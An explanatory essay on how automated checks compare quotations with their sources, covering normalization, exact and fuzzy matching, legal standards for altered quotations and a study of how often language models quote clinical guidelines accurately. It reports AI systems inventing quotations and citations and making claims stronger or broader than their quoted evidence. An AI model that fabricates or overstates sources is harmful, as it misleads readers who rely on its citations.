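# Exact and fuzzy matching in automated faithfulness checks

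## What does a faithfulness check compare, and which differences matter?

A faithfulness check is an automatic test of whether a text agrees with its source, the document it is supposed to be based on, such as a court opinion, a clinical report or a book. The text usually comes from a language model, which can write fluent quotations and summaries even when the source contains nothing like them. A person can easily catch these errors by reading the source, but few people have time to check every sentence, so programmers have tried to automate the comparison.

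A faithfulness check tests only whether a text agrees with its source, not whether either is true. If a report gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, a faithful summary repeats the wrong figure, and silently correcting it would make the summary unfaithful. Much of the check's appeal is that it needs no knowledge of chemistry, but this also means that a summary can pass with the wrong figure in it.

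### Finding, comparing, deciding

A faithfulness check must find the passage the text relies on, which may be a single line in a long report, and compare the two. It must then use the result to decide what to do with the text, usually to accept or reject it, though a cautious designer may also send doubtful cases to a person.

Much citation checking only confirms that the cited source exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes Citation Lookup, a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records. It takes the user to the case a citation points to, which exposes cases that a chatbot has invented. Such inventions are common. A public database that Hicks cites lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. But an AI-written brief may also cite a real case for a point the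 judges never made. Hicks acknowledges that the tool can't help with this and that somebody has to read the case.

What a faithfulness check should look for depends on whether the text is presented as a quotation or a paraphrase. A quotation must reproduce the source's exact words, but a paraphrase only has to preserve the content. "The panel turned the dose down that spring" may be a faithful paraphrase of a report that shares almost no words with it. The same wording can therefore be acceptable as a paraphrase and false as a quotation. A journalist whose apology appears in Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* had taken wording from AI summaries of reports and presented it as quotations from people. The journalist conceded that it should have appeared as paraphrase. One of the people misquoted replied that a paraphrase would also have been wrong, because there had been no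 statement to paraphrase.

There are three common ways to make the comparison. An exact match accepts a quotation only if it appears in the source character for character. A fuzzy match scores how similar the quotation is to the source passage and accepts it if the score reaches a set threshold. A meaning-based metric uses a trained model to score the two texts on meaning, ignoring spelling. All three work for quotations, but only the meaning-based metric is of much use for paraphrases.

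### The quotations in *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026, the American media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. He disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in researching, writing and editing it. Within a week, The New York Times had found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the parts its reporter reviewed; the article also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) put the final number at 26 faulty quotations. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, gives about 20 fabricated by AI. Rosenbaum's figure presumably also includes genuine words attributed to the wrong source.

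The examples in the Miami Herald would fail a faithfulness check for different reasons. Rosenbaum quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher on language models as mirrors, but she told the Times that she never said it, so a search would find no matching passage. He also quoted the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett from her book *How Emotions Are Made*. She replied that the quotations "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". A faithfulness check could have established that the words are missing from the book, but psychologists would have to judge whether they are wrong. The words he took from Meredith Broussard were real, but she spoke them in a 2023 radio interview, and they do not appear in the book he cited. A check that searched the whole internet would have accepted them, while a check against the cited book would have correctly rejected them, because a quotation includes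 a claim about its source.

The quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre is the hardest of these. Its opening was accurate, but McIntyre did not recognise the rest as his own wording. He thought someone might fairly say it about his work "without the quotation marks", so it would be acceptable as a paraphrase but not as a quotation. Because part of the sentence is genuine, a lenient comparison might well accept all of it. Rosenbaum describes a related problem, in which the AI "fixed" some of the quotations during editing. A genuine quotation with a few words improved keeps most of its characters, so it resembles its source far more closely than an invented one does.

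Human review did not catch these errors, even though the book went through five editorial rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes and, according to Harbinger, some 30 people worked on it. Rosenbaum's explanation is that sloppy errors, such as dead links, were easy to spot, while some of those that read cleanly survived. This is plausible, because an editor who reads for sense will pause at a quotation that sounds wrong, and McIntyre himself found the ideas in the suspect passages consistent with his work. The podcast notes advise opening every link and confirming that the exact quoted words appear on the page, which is exact matching done by hand. This check would have caught the invented quotations, at least wherever the source was available to search, but it would also reject many honest ones.

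### One sentence and five changes

Take the following sentence, which will serve as the example throughout:

"The committee did not approve the 1.5 mg dose on 12 March 2024."

It has 63 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Edit distance here is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The table gives five ways a quotation might differ from its source.

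| Change | What the reader sees | Edits | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not " dropped | did approve the 1.5 mg dose | 4 | Reverses the decision |
| 1.5 becomes 15 | the 15 mg dose | 1 | Multiplies the dose by ten |
| 2024 becomes 2021 | 12 March 2021 | 1 | Moves the decision three years back |
| "committee" scanned as "cornmittee" | The cornmittee did not approve | 2 | None |
| Word hyphenated at a line break | "ap-" on one line, "prove" on the next | 2 | None |

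Dropping "not" takes four deletions, three for the letters and one for a space. When scanning software reads "m" as "rn", it substitutes one letter and inserts another. The line break adds a hyphen and a newline character. The two harmless differences would normally be in the stored copy of the source and the three harmful ones in the quotation, but edit distance is the same in both directions, so the count cannot be used to tell which side is wrong.

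A check can make two kinds of mistake with these variants. A false accept is passing a text whose meaning differs from the source's, as the check would if it let the 15 mg dose through. It can also falsely reject a faithful text, for instance because the stored scan of the report has "cornmittee" where the quotation correctly has "committee". In a medical setting, a false accept is clearly worse. False rejects do harm more slowly, because people who have to dismiss many false alarms are likely to check later ones less carefully than they should.

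In this table, exact matching produces no false accepts and two false rejects. Allowing enough edits to accept the bad scan would also accept the wrong year and the wrong dose, because each harmless change takes two edits and a changed digit takes only one. This problem arises even before a similarity formula weighs the edits, since an edit count measures how much has changed, but the reader needs to know what has changed.

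The tolerance in a fuzzy match should approximate a standard for which differences matter. Editors and judges have had to decide this for human writers, and their standards are surprisingly precise.

### What a quoter may change without saying so

*The Chicago Manual of Style* is the usual guide for American book publishers. In CMOS Shop Talk's *Section 13.7 in the Spotlight* (2015), its staff start from the rule of thumb that changes to quotations "are not permitted, period", and then list the exceptions. A writer may switch between double and single quotation marks, change the case of the first letter, and drop or replace the closing punctuation so that the quotation fits its new sentence. A writer may also turn hyphens used as dashes into proper dashes, make straight quotation marks curly, remove note numbers, and correct insignificant misspellings. All these changes can be made without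 telling the reader. The marker [sic], which shows that an error was in the original, is appropriate only when the error bears on the discussion. The staff call it "editorial heresy" to copyedit a quotation to match the house style of the new document. That post uses the manual's sixteenth edition, but CMOS Shop Talk's *Chicago Style Workout 13* (2017), since updated for the eighteenth, keeps the principle that the wording should be exact, with some latitude in punctuation, capitals and spelling where the surrounding text needs it.

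For a programmer, the Chicago list of silent changes is close to a specification. A check can undo most of these changes by normalizing both texts, that is, rewriting them into a common form, and then comparing them strictly. The list sorts changes by kind rather than amount, so it allows curling every quotation mark in a page of dialogue, which may take forty edits, but not replacing even one short word.

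Corrected typos are the hardest difference to classify. Changing "poeple" to "people" is uncontroversial. But if the source has "15 mg" and the context makes it fairly clear that the writer meant "1.5 mg", a quoter who silently corrects this one-character typo also changes a dose. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* offers no rule for such cases. It asks scholars to acknowledge corrections, allows some minor errors to be corrected without acknowledgment, and says that all this takes considerable editorial judgment.

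Other professions set different limits on changing a quotation. The Associated Press stylebook, which most American print newsrooms follow, forbids any alteration, "even to correct minor grammatical errors or word usage", as quoted in News Literacy Matters' *Should a journalist use direct quotations with someone whose English is poor* (2019). Practice seems to have been looser. American Journalism Review found that most journalists were willing to fix simple grammar but were widely divided about anything beyond that. Lawyers avoid changing even the capitalization of a first letter without marking it. But LawProse, which trains lawyers in writing, accepts seven unmarked adjustments, including replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones and the old long "s", which looks like an "f", with a modern "s", so that "kindnefs" becomes "kindness". Chicago and the lawyers therefore both allow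 unmarked typographic changes, but the guides disagree about correcting mistakes in the words themselves.

Larger changes are legitimate if the writer marks them. Square brackets enclose anything the writer has added or altered. In an example from Macmillan's *Indicating changes in a quotation*, a student quotes a character in a novel on "the damn whistling [of the rockets]", where the bracketed words are the student's own. An ellipsis (...) marks an omission. Before comparing a quotation with its source, a check has to remove the bracketed words, which the source does not contain, and split the quotation at each ellipsis. It then looks for each piece separately.

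A quotation can misrepresent its source even when every fragment in it is exact. Macmillan's *Ellipsis Marks* gives a sentence in which magicians create illusions but audience members sometimes want to believe that magic is real. Cutting the middle produces "Magicians . . . want to believe that magic is real", which keeps the original words in order but attributes the audience's belief to the magicians. Queen's University's *Ellipses and Brackets* forbids any ellipsis that changes or misrepresents the meaning of the source. The committee's sentence can be cut in the same way. "The committee did . . . approve the 1.5 mg dose" consists of two exact fragments and a properly marked omission, but it states the opposite of what happened. A check that looked for each fragment separately would accept it.

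### *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*

Style guides describe what a careful writer does but are less informative about which departures matter. The fullest discussion of that question comes from a libel case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until he turned against Freud's theories and the board dismissed him. Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length and wrote about him in The New Yorker in 1983, with long passages in quotation marks, and Alfred A. Knopf published the work as a book the next year. Masson came across as vain and foolish, largely in what appeared to be his own words. Malcolm maintained that she had quoted him "almost word for word", apart from corrections of syntax. Six passages reached the Court, and none of them matched anything in more than 40 hours of tape.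 Malcolm said that some conversations had not been recorded and that she had worked from notes, which Masson denied.

Because Masson was a public figure, American law required him to show that Malcolm had published a falsehood knowingly or recklessly, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when an altered quotation is false. It rejected two tests. Masson's lawyers proposed that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax is enough. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, replied that reporters inevitably tidy speech when they turn it into print, and that he could think of no way for a court to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what the statement conveys to a reasonable reader. The Court of Appeals had protected an altered quotation so long as it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Kennedy objected that quotation marks indicate the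 speaker's own words, not an interpretation of them, and that allowing interpretation inside them would leave quotations without any real meaning.

The court therefore held that a deliberate alteration does not amount to knowing falsity unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". In the government's electronic copy of the opinion, a line-end hyphen splits the word "meaning" in that phrase, and "dispositive" appears as "dis positive" in the next sentence, so an accurate quotation of the holding would fail an exact match against the official file.

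The majority's application of the test is more instructive than the formula. Masson had explained on tape that he took the name Moussaieff because he "just liked it", and talked about returning to his roots. Malcolm printed "it sounded better". The words are almost entirely different, but the Court found the difference immaterial. It did find a material difference in a passage about Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, who had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. On the tape, Eissler tells Masson that silence would be honourable and would save face, and that the archives might eventually take him back. Masson answers that Eissler "had the wrong man". Malcolm kept the appeal to honour and cut the other inducements. Mainly because of those cuts, Masson seemed to describe himself as the wrong man to do the honourable thing.

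In two more passages, the substance of the quotation was not on the tape. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that colleagues treated him as an "intellectual gigolo", but the closest remark on the tape was that he was too junior for important analysts to be seen with. She also quoted him as predicting that people would call him the greatest analyst after Freud who ever lived. The last sentence of that quotation, "analysis stands or falls with me now", is on the tape almost word for word, but it did not make up for the rest. In another passage, Masson appeared not to know why he had put an insulting remark into a lecture, although on tape he had said it was because he believed it. The majority decided that a jury could find a material difference in five of the six passages.

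The U.S. Supreme Court also distinguished faithfulness from truth, by separating the question of what a person said from whether it is true. Kennedy observed that nobody has to determine whether Masson was the greatest analyst who ever lived to see that falsely reporting that he had said so might injure him.

A faithfulness check can use the part of the test that concerns meaning and leave out the part that concerns reputation. A change of wording is a material alteration if it changes what a reader takes the source to say. In the committee's sentence, the lost "not", the 15 mg and the year 2021 are material alterations, but the bad scan and the hyphen are not. An ideal tolerance would accept every difference except material alterations.

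The test leaves room for dispute, and judges reading the same transcripts in this case reached different conclusions. Masson had talked on tape about great parties at Freud's house and, possibly in a different context, about passing women on to a friend. Malcolm quoted him as planning to make the house a place of "sex, women, fun". The majority called this "a closer question" and left it to a jury. Two lower courts, applying a looser test, had found nothing for a jury to decide in any of the six passages. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, would have sent all six to trial.

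White objected partly on principle. On the facts the Court had to assume, Malcolm put words in quotation marks knowing that Masson had not spoken them, and White considered that a knowing falsehood. He complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He also thought the rule was harder to administer, and asked why a writer who is unsure of the words should not just leave the quotation marks off. His argument seems to me stronger for software than it was for Malcolm, because a program with the source on file does not have to rely on a failing memory or illegible notes.

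Someone also has to apply the majority's test, and Denniston (1991) assigns that role to the jury in the headline *Masson Ruling Sets Up Jury As Editor*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the case took two jury trials to finish. The second jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires, so Masson lost.

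A program has only the two texts to compare, whereas a jury can hear argument about what a reasonable reader would have understood. Whether a difference is material may depend on how the reader intends to use the quotation, which is outside both texts. A reader who wants to know whether the committee ever refused the 1.5 mg dose gets the right answer from the version dated 2021, but the same edit misleads a reader who is working out which patients received the drug before the refusal.

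## What does an exact match accept, and what does it prove?

An exact match uses a substring search, which works on the same principle as the "find" command in a web browser. The program lines up the quotation with the start of the source and compares the two character by character. When it finds a difference, it moves the quotation one character along and starts again, until every character matches or it reaches the end of the source.

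A substring search ignores word and sentence boundaries, so even a raw exact match can produce false accepts. The committee's sentence contains "1.5 mg dose", so the search will accept the quotation "5 mg dose", which more than triples the dose. It will also find "effective against the virus" inside "ineffective against the virus". Requiring every match to begin and end at a word boundary prevents the second error but not the first, because the usual definition treats the decimal point as a boundary. Decimal numbers therefore need a separate rule. No word-boundary rule would reject "approve the 1.5 mg dose on 12 March 2024", which leaves out the "not" immediately before it in the source.

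### Why honest quotations fail

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, and a substring search compares those numbers. The straight apostrophe on a keyboard and the curly one in a printed book have different numbers. So do the hyphen, the en dash and the minus sign, which are hard to tell apart on a screen. A line break is also a character, so a quotation typed on one line does not match a source that splits the same words across two lines. Typesetters often join "f" and "i" into a single shape, called a ligature, which a PDF may store as one character. A search for "final" then fails even though the word is visible on the page.

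The committee's sentence could also fail because of something even less visible, the no-break space that typesetters like to put between "1.5" and "mg" to keep the number and its unit on the same line. It looks like any other space, but someone who typed the sentence perfectly with an ordinary space would fail the check. *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, says that programmers sometimes have "naïve expectations" about which similar strings will match.

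Normalization removes these differences in a series of separate steps before the search begins. Each step makes the match ignore some kind of difference, but may also hide something else.

| Step | What it forgives | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical Unicode form | Two encodings of the same accented letter | Nothing a reader would see |
| Compatibility Unicode form | Ligatures, no-break spaces | 10⁶ becomes 106 |
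| Lower-casing | A changed first letter | MW (megawatts) and mW (milliwatts) both become mw |
| Folding quotation marks and dashes | Curly or straight marks, long or short dashes | Little, since a mark remains |
| Collapsing whitespace | Line breaks, double spaces | Little, since one space remains |
| Removing reference markers | Note numbers in the source | An exponent that looks like a note number |
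| Deleting punctuation | A missing comma or full stop | 1.5 becomes 15 |

The first two steps come from Unicode, which defines two degrees of sameness. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character. For example, "é" may be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium advises programs to always treat such pairs as equal, and a faithfulness check can do so without risk.

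*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) describes a looser compatibility equivalence, which covers characters that are in some sense the same but may look different. Normalizing text this way splits the "fi" ligature into two letters, turns a no-break space into an ordinary one, and replaces the old long "s" with a modern one. Lawyers may make that last change to a quotation without marking it. Curly quotation marks and most dashes stay as they are because they are distinct characters in Unicode, so a check needs its own list for those. The standard warns that the compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", since they can erase distinctions that matter to the meaning.

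Lower-casing both texts allows a quotation to match even if the writer changed the case of its first letter, as Chicago permits. A more thorough method, case folding, also turns German "ß" into "ss". W3C points out that folding permanently loses information, because the result doesn't show which form the author wrote. The loss from either method is trivial in most English prose, but in a report on power stations it can make "MW" (megawatts) match "mW" (milliwatts), which differ by a factor of a billion.

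Whitespace is simpler to handle. Another W3C draft, on searching within documents, requires programs to normalize the different kinds of space so that a match can succeed. Most checks replace every run of spaces and line breaks with one space. This does not rejoin a word hyphenated at a line break, because "ap-" and "prove" become "ap- prove". A further rule can delete the hyphen and join the halves, but it will turn "follow-up" into "followup" if the line breaks after the hyphen. Deleting every space in both texts avoids some of these problems but creates a worse one, because "a typical response" then matches "atypical response".

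Reference markers have to be removed before compatibility normalization, which turns superscript digits into ordinary ones. If a source has "2024³", where the 3 refers to a note, normalization produces "20243", and an accurate quotation without the marker fails to match. But a rule that removes every superscript digit will also remove exponents, such as the 6 in 10⁶, because note markers and exponents use the same characters.

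### How normalization loses a decimal point

Deleting punctuation is the most dangerous step in the table, and SQuAD, one of the best-known tests of language models, relies on it. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests whether a model can answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The "exact match" function in its official scoring script, hosted on Hugging Face, lower-cases the model's answer and the reference answer, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", removes extra spaces, and then checks whether the results are identical.

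The function turns "the 1.5 mg dose" into "15 mg dose" by deleting the decimal point and then the article. It turns "the 15 mg dose" into the same string, so it reports an exact match between two doses that differ by a factor of ten.

The script deletes the 32 characters that Python's *string* module lists as punctuation, including the hyphen, the slash, the percent sign and the less-than and greater-than signs. A temperature of -5 becomes 5, and blood pressure targets of <130/80 and >130/80 both become 13080. The script also removes articles, and because it has already lower-cased the text, it deletes the "A" in "vitamin A deficiency" as well.

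The script removes only the punctuation in Python's list, which contains just the basic keyboard characters, so it leaves curly quotation marks, en dashes and true minus signs in place. It will accept "5" for "-5" if the minus sign was typed as a hyphen, but it rejects "Freud's" if one text has a straight apostrophe and the other a curly one. A quotation check should catch the missing minus sign and ignore the difference in apostrophes.

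None of this is a serious fault in SQuAD, where the answers are short and a model that adds a full stop deserves full credit. But a programmer could see a function called "exact match" and wrongly use it to check quotations. Hugging Face's general-purpose exact match function is strict by default but has options to ignore case, punctuation and even digits. In the examples that come with it, four pairs of strings score 0.25 under the default settings. With every option on and a few more strings deleted, they score 1.0, and "agent007" counts as an exact match for "agent". An exact match rate therefore means little without a list of what was removed before the comparison.

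VisualQA's *Results Format*, which covers a benchmark of questions about images, has more careful rules. It keeps decimal points, and it keeps colons because they often belong to times. It removes the comma from 100,978 without leaving a space, but it replaces nearly all other punctuation with a space, so a minus sign still disappears.

Superscripts can cause errors even when nothing is deleted. Suppose a paper reports a dose of 5 × 10⁶ cells, which is five million. The compatibility step turns this into 5 × 106, or 530, so a quotation that gives the dose as 5 × 106 passes. Turning the step off doesn't fully solve the problem, because software that extracts text from PDFs often flattens superscripts in the stored source. The correct quotation then has 10⁶ while the stored copy has 106, and only the compatibility step lets them match.

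Normalization steps that are acceptable separately may cause serious errors together. The compatibility step turns 10⁻⁶ into 10−6, which still has its minus sign. If the next step removes dashes, the result is 106, which is also what 10⁶ becomes, so the check can no longer distinguish a millionth from a million.

The order of the steps can cause false rejects too. DROP is a benchmark in which models count, sort or do arithmetic with facts from a passage. When Hugging Face added it to a public ranking of models, most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* explains that the scoring code split each answer at spaces and hyphens, then rewrote the numbers in a standard form, so that "10" became "10.0". Models often wrote the correct number followed by a line break and more text. The code did not split at line breaks, so the "10" stayed attached to the next word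 and was not converted. A later step separated them, but the resulting "10" could not match the reference answer, which had already been converted to "10.0".

On the same benchmark, DROP, the software cut off each model's answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12. None of the five models that the investigators examined closely got any decimal answer right. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

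### Brackets and ellipses

Punctuation that marks an editorial change, such as square brackets, needs separate treatment. LinkML's *How It Works* documents a free tool that checks quotations in scientific databases against the papers they cite. Its developers rejected fuzzy matching because they wanted no false positives from "close enough" matches. The tool normalizes both texts, deletes anything in square brackets and runs a substring search. It replaces the hyphen in the protein name "c-Abl" with a space. If it also replaces decimal points with spaces, 1.5 becomes "1 5", which is still different from 15.

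The check deletes bracketed words before matching because, by convention, they are the writer's own. If the source reads "The committee did approve the 1.5 mg dose", the quotation "The committee did [not] approve the 1.5 mg dose" will therefore pass. A reader can see the brackets, but may take the pass as confirmation that the addition was fair. The rule can also reject honest quotations. If a writer replaces "it" with "[the committee]" in the middle of a sentence, the quotation will fail, because deleting the bracketed words does not put "it" back.

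An ellipsis is harder to check because it lets the quotation skip text that the check never examines. LinkML's tool requires each part of the quotation to exist in the source but does not limit the distance between parts, so a quotation could join the start of one sentence to the end of another twenty pages later. The tool in *Quote Verification Approach*, which is for researchers who analyse interviews and similar texts, does limit that distance. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the parts to appear in their original order within one section of the source.

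These restrictions prevent a writer from assembling a quotation out of distant fragments. They still allow "The committee did ... approve the 1.5 mg dose", which keeps both parts in the right order and omits only the word "not". Misleading cuts are often very short, because removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Another weakness of Zhang and colleagues' rule is that it ignores any fragment shorter than ten characters, provided that at least two longer ones remain. This presumably stops the check from relying on fragments that could match anywhere, but it also lets through short fragments that are not in the source. "The committee did not approve the ... 15 mg ... dose on 12 March 2024" would pass, because the check skips the five characters that contain the wrong dose. This probably made little difference in their experiment, since for most of the models fewer than 1% of quotations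 needed the ellipsis rule.

### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

The experiment in *Verifiable by Construction* is the best available evidence on how often language models pass an exact match and how much a pass proves. Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built a system to answer clinicians' questions from four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They had a language model write 222 questions, three on each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

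Fourteen models from six companies answered each question in two or three short sentences. Each model had to follow every claim with a short quotation, copied word for word from a named section of a guideline. For each question, all the models received the same sections, so none had an advantage in finding the right passage. A program then searched for each quotation in the section the model had named.

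A quotation could pass through an exact match, a match after normalization, or the ellipsis rule. Normalization put the text into a canonical Unicode form, lower-cased it, standardized quotation marks and dashes, collapsed whitespace, and removed reference markers, bullets and table markup. It kept punctuation, so 1.5 and 15 remained different.

| Model | Exact (%) | After normalization (%) | With an ellipsis (%) | Total passing (%) |
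|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 78.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 |

Ten of the fourteen models copied at least 90% of their quotations exactly, and GPT-5.4 mini copied 88.5%. The other three, all small models, did much worse. A raw exact match rejects quotations that differ from the source only in things like capitals, dashes and reference markers, while a normalized match accepts them. Normalization changed the result for only about five of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations, but for nearly a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's 783. Another 31% of Haiku's quotations failed every version of the test.

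Only GPT-4.1 mini had many quotations accepted under the ellipsis rule, about 33 of 450. Because that rule checks so little, a cautious reader would want to review those quotations by hand.

Copying errors therefore seem to be mainly a problem with small models, at least when the source is in the model's context and the quotation is short. A system can avoid most of these errors by having the model identify a passage and a program copy it.

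### Genuine quotations that do not support the claim

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the quotations supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached at least one genuine quotation to 98.0% of them, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation (%) | Claims fully supported by it (%) | After searching the sections the model read (%) |
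|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

The quotations were nearly always relevant. Of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a genuine quotation, 244 had full support, 399 had partial support and two had none. No quotation contradicted its claim. The usual problem was that the claim included a detail the quotation did not mention. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended that a pregnant patient take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A reader who saw that the quotation was genuine could easily assume that it also covered the timing.

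Forty claims made a recommendation stronger than the quotation did, for instance by changing "may consider" to "should". Nine applied a recommendation to more people than the guideline did, and five presented an association as a cause. Changes like these would count as material alterations inside quotation marks, but an exact match does not detect them here because it checks only the quotation, and they were in the model's own sentence.

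Most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. For each claim that went beyond its quotation, the researchers had a language model search all the guideline sections that the answering model had read and copy out a passage supporting the rest. A program then confirmed that the passage was there. This process found support for 316 of the 345 such claims by Claude Opus 5, raising its share of supported claims to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had apparently taken most of its details from the guidelines but quoted too little of them.

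This was partly because Zhang and colleagues asked the models for a "short" quotation. When they asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, quotations became 27% longer on average, and the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Some of that rise may be chance, since two repeats of the original experiment gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer claims than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to support. But length explains only part of the difference between the models, because among claims of fewer than 25 words, quotations fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

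All these figures depend on the judge, another language model called DeepSeek V4 Flash. It saw the question, the claim and the quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported all, some or none of the claim's points, or contradicted the claim. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts. To test the judge, two of them labelled 70 claims without seeing its decisions. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the claims and the other on 88.6%. Their Cohen's kappa scores with the judge were 0.858 and 0.810, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two researchers agreed with each other about as well, at 0.853.

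When the judge and the two people disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Both people accepted all 30 claims it had found fully supported, but one also accepted four, and the other five, of the 30 it had found only partly supported. If the judge was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, the true figure would be about 46% instead of 37.1%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, but more than half of the claims would still lack full support. Another judge, Grok 4.3, was even stricter, finding full support for 29.6% of the claims that Claude Opus 5 had backed with a genuine quotation, compared with 37.8% for DeepSeek. The human test did not cover the search for missing evidence, so the 85.1% is less certain than the other figures.

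The questions were also easier than real ones. Each came from a subsection of the guidelines, so the researchers knew the guidelines contained an answer. Clinicians also ask questions that no guideline answers, and a model may then have nothing suitable to quote. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions and found them reasonable, with wording changes to five, but their review shows only that the questions made sense. Zhang and colleagues describe the conditions as close to the best case and expect performance could be lower where the evidence is missing.

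### What a match establishes

An exact match proves that a string of characters appears in the stored copy of the source. A long match is strong evidence that the quotation was not invented, because forty characters in a row are very unlikely to match by accident. Short matches prove much less. LinkML's developers note that a two-character excerpt matches almost any paper by chance, and that an empty one matches every document. Their tool always rejects empty excerpts, but a minimum length is optional and off by default.

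The stored copy may differ from what the author published. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, transcribe the guidelines' figures and tables into plain text. If GPT-4o misread a dose in a table, a model could quote the wrong dose exactly and pass the check. The stored copy may also be incomplete. For most papers in the PubMed database, LinkML's tool can retrieve only the abstract, so it will reject a genuine quotation from the body of the paper. Its error message mentions this possibility.

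A real quotation can also be cited to the wrong place, as Broussard's was. This matters to lawyers, who cite the exact page. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real American legal briefs and asked language models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because page information is hard to get without a commercial subscription.

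Liu and colleagues also distinguished misquotation from misrepresentation. They created each misquotation by replacing one or two words with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". They created each misrepresentation by changing the lawyer's account of what the court had decided. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresentations. A substring search with access to the opinions would have found all the misquotations, although none of them changed the meaning. It could not have found the misrepresentations, because a lawyer's summary of a decision is a paraphrase, with no exact wording to look up.

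## How do fuzzy matchers score a near match?

Normalization removes only differences that a programmer can list in advance. It helps little when scanning software turns "committee" into "cornmittee", because scanners misread letters in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each. A fuzzy match needs no such rules, because it scores how similar two pieces of text are, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Programmers use several formulas for the score, and some give a perfect score to a quotation that reverses its source's meaning.

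### Levenshtein distance

The edit counts given earlier for the committee's sentence are Levenshtein distances. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the measure in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

Trying every possible series of edits to find the shortest would take far too long, so programs build up the answer from shorter pieces. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. If one piece is empty, the distance is just the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise, D(i, j) is the smallest of these numbers:

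- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for deleting a character of the first text
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for inserting a character of the second text
- D(i − 1, j − 1), if the two pieces end in the same character, or D(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if one character has to replace the other

The bad scan turned "com" into "corn". The program fills in a table for these two strings from the top left, and each cell depends only on the cells directly above it, directly to its left, and diagonally above and to the left.

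| | (empty) | c | o | r | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, which is 2, as counted earlier. The rest of the sentence is identical in both versions, so the distance for the whole sentence is also 2. A table for the whole sentence would have about 4,000 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly.

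To turn the distance into a similarity, the usual method is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer text

Changing 2024 to 2021 takes one edit in 63 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/63, or 0.984. The scan with "cornmittee" has 64 characters and scores 1 − 2/64, or 0.969. Dropping "not " scores 1 − 4/63, or 0.937.

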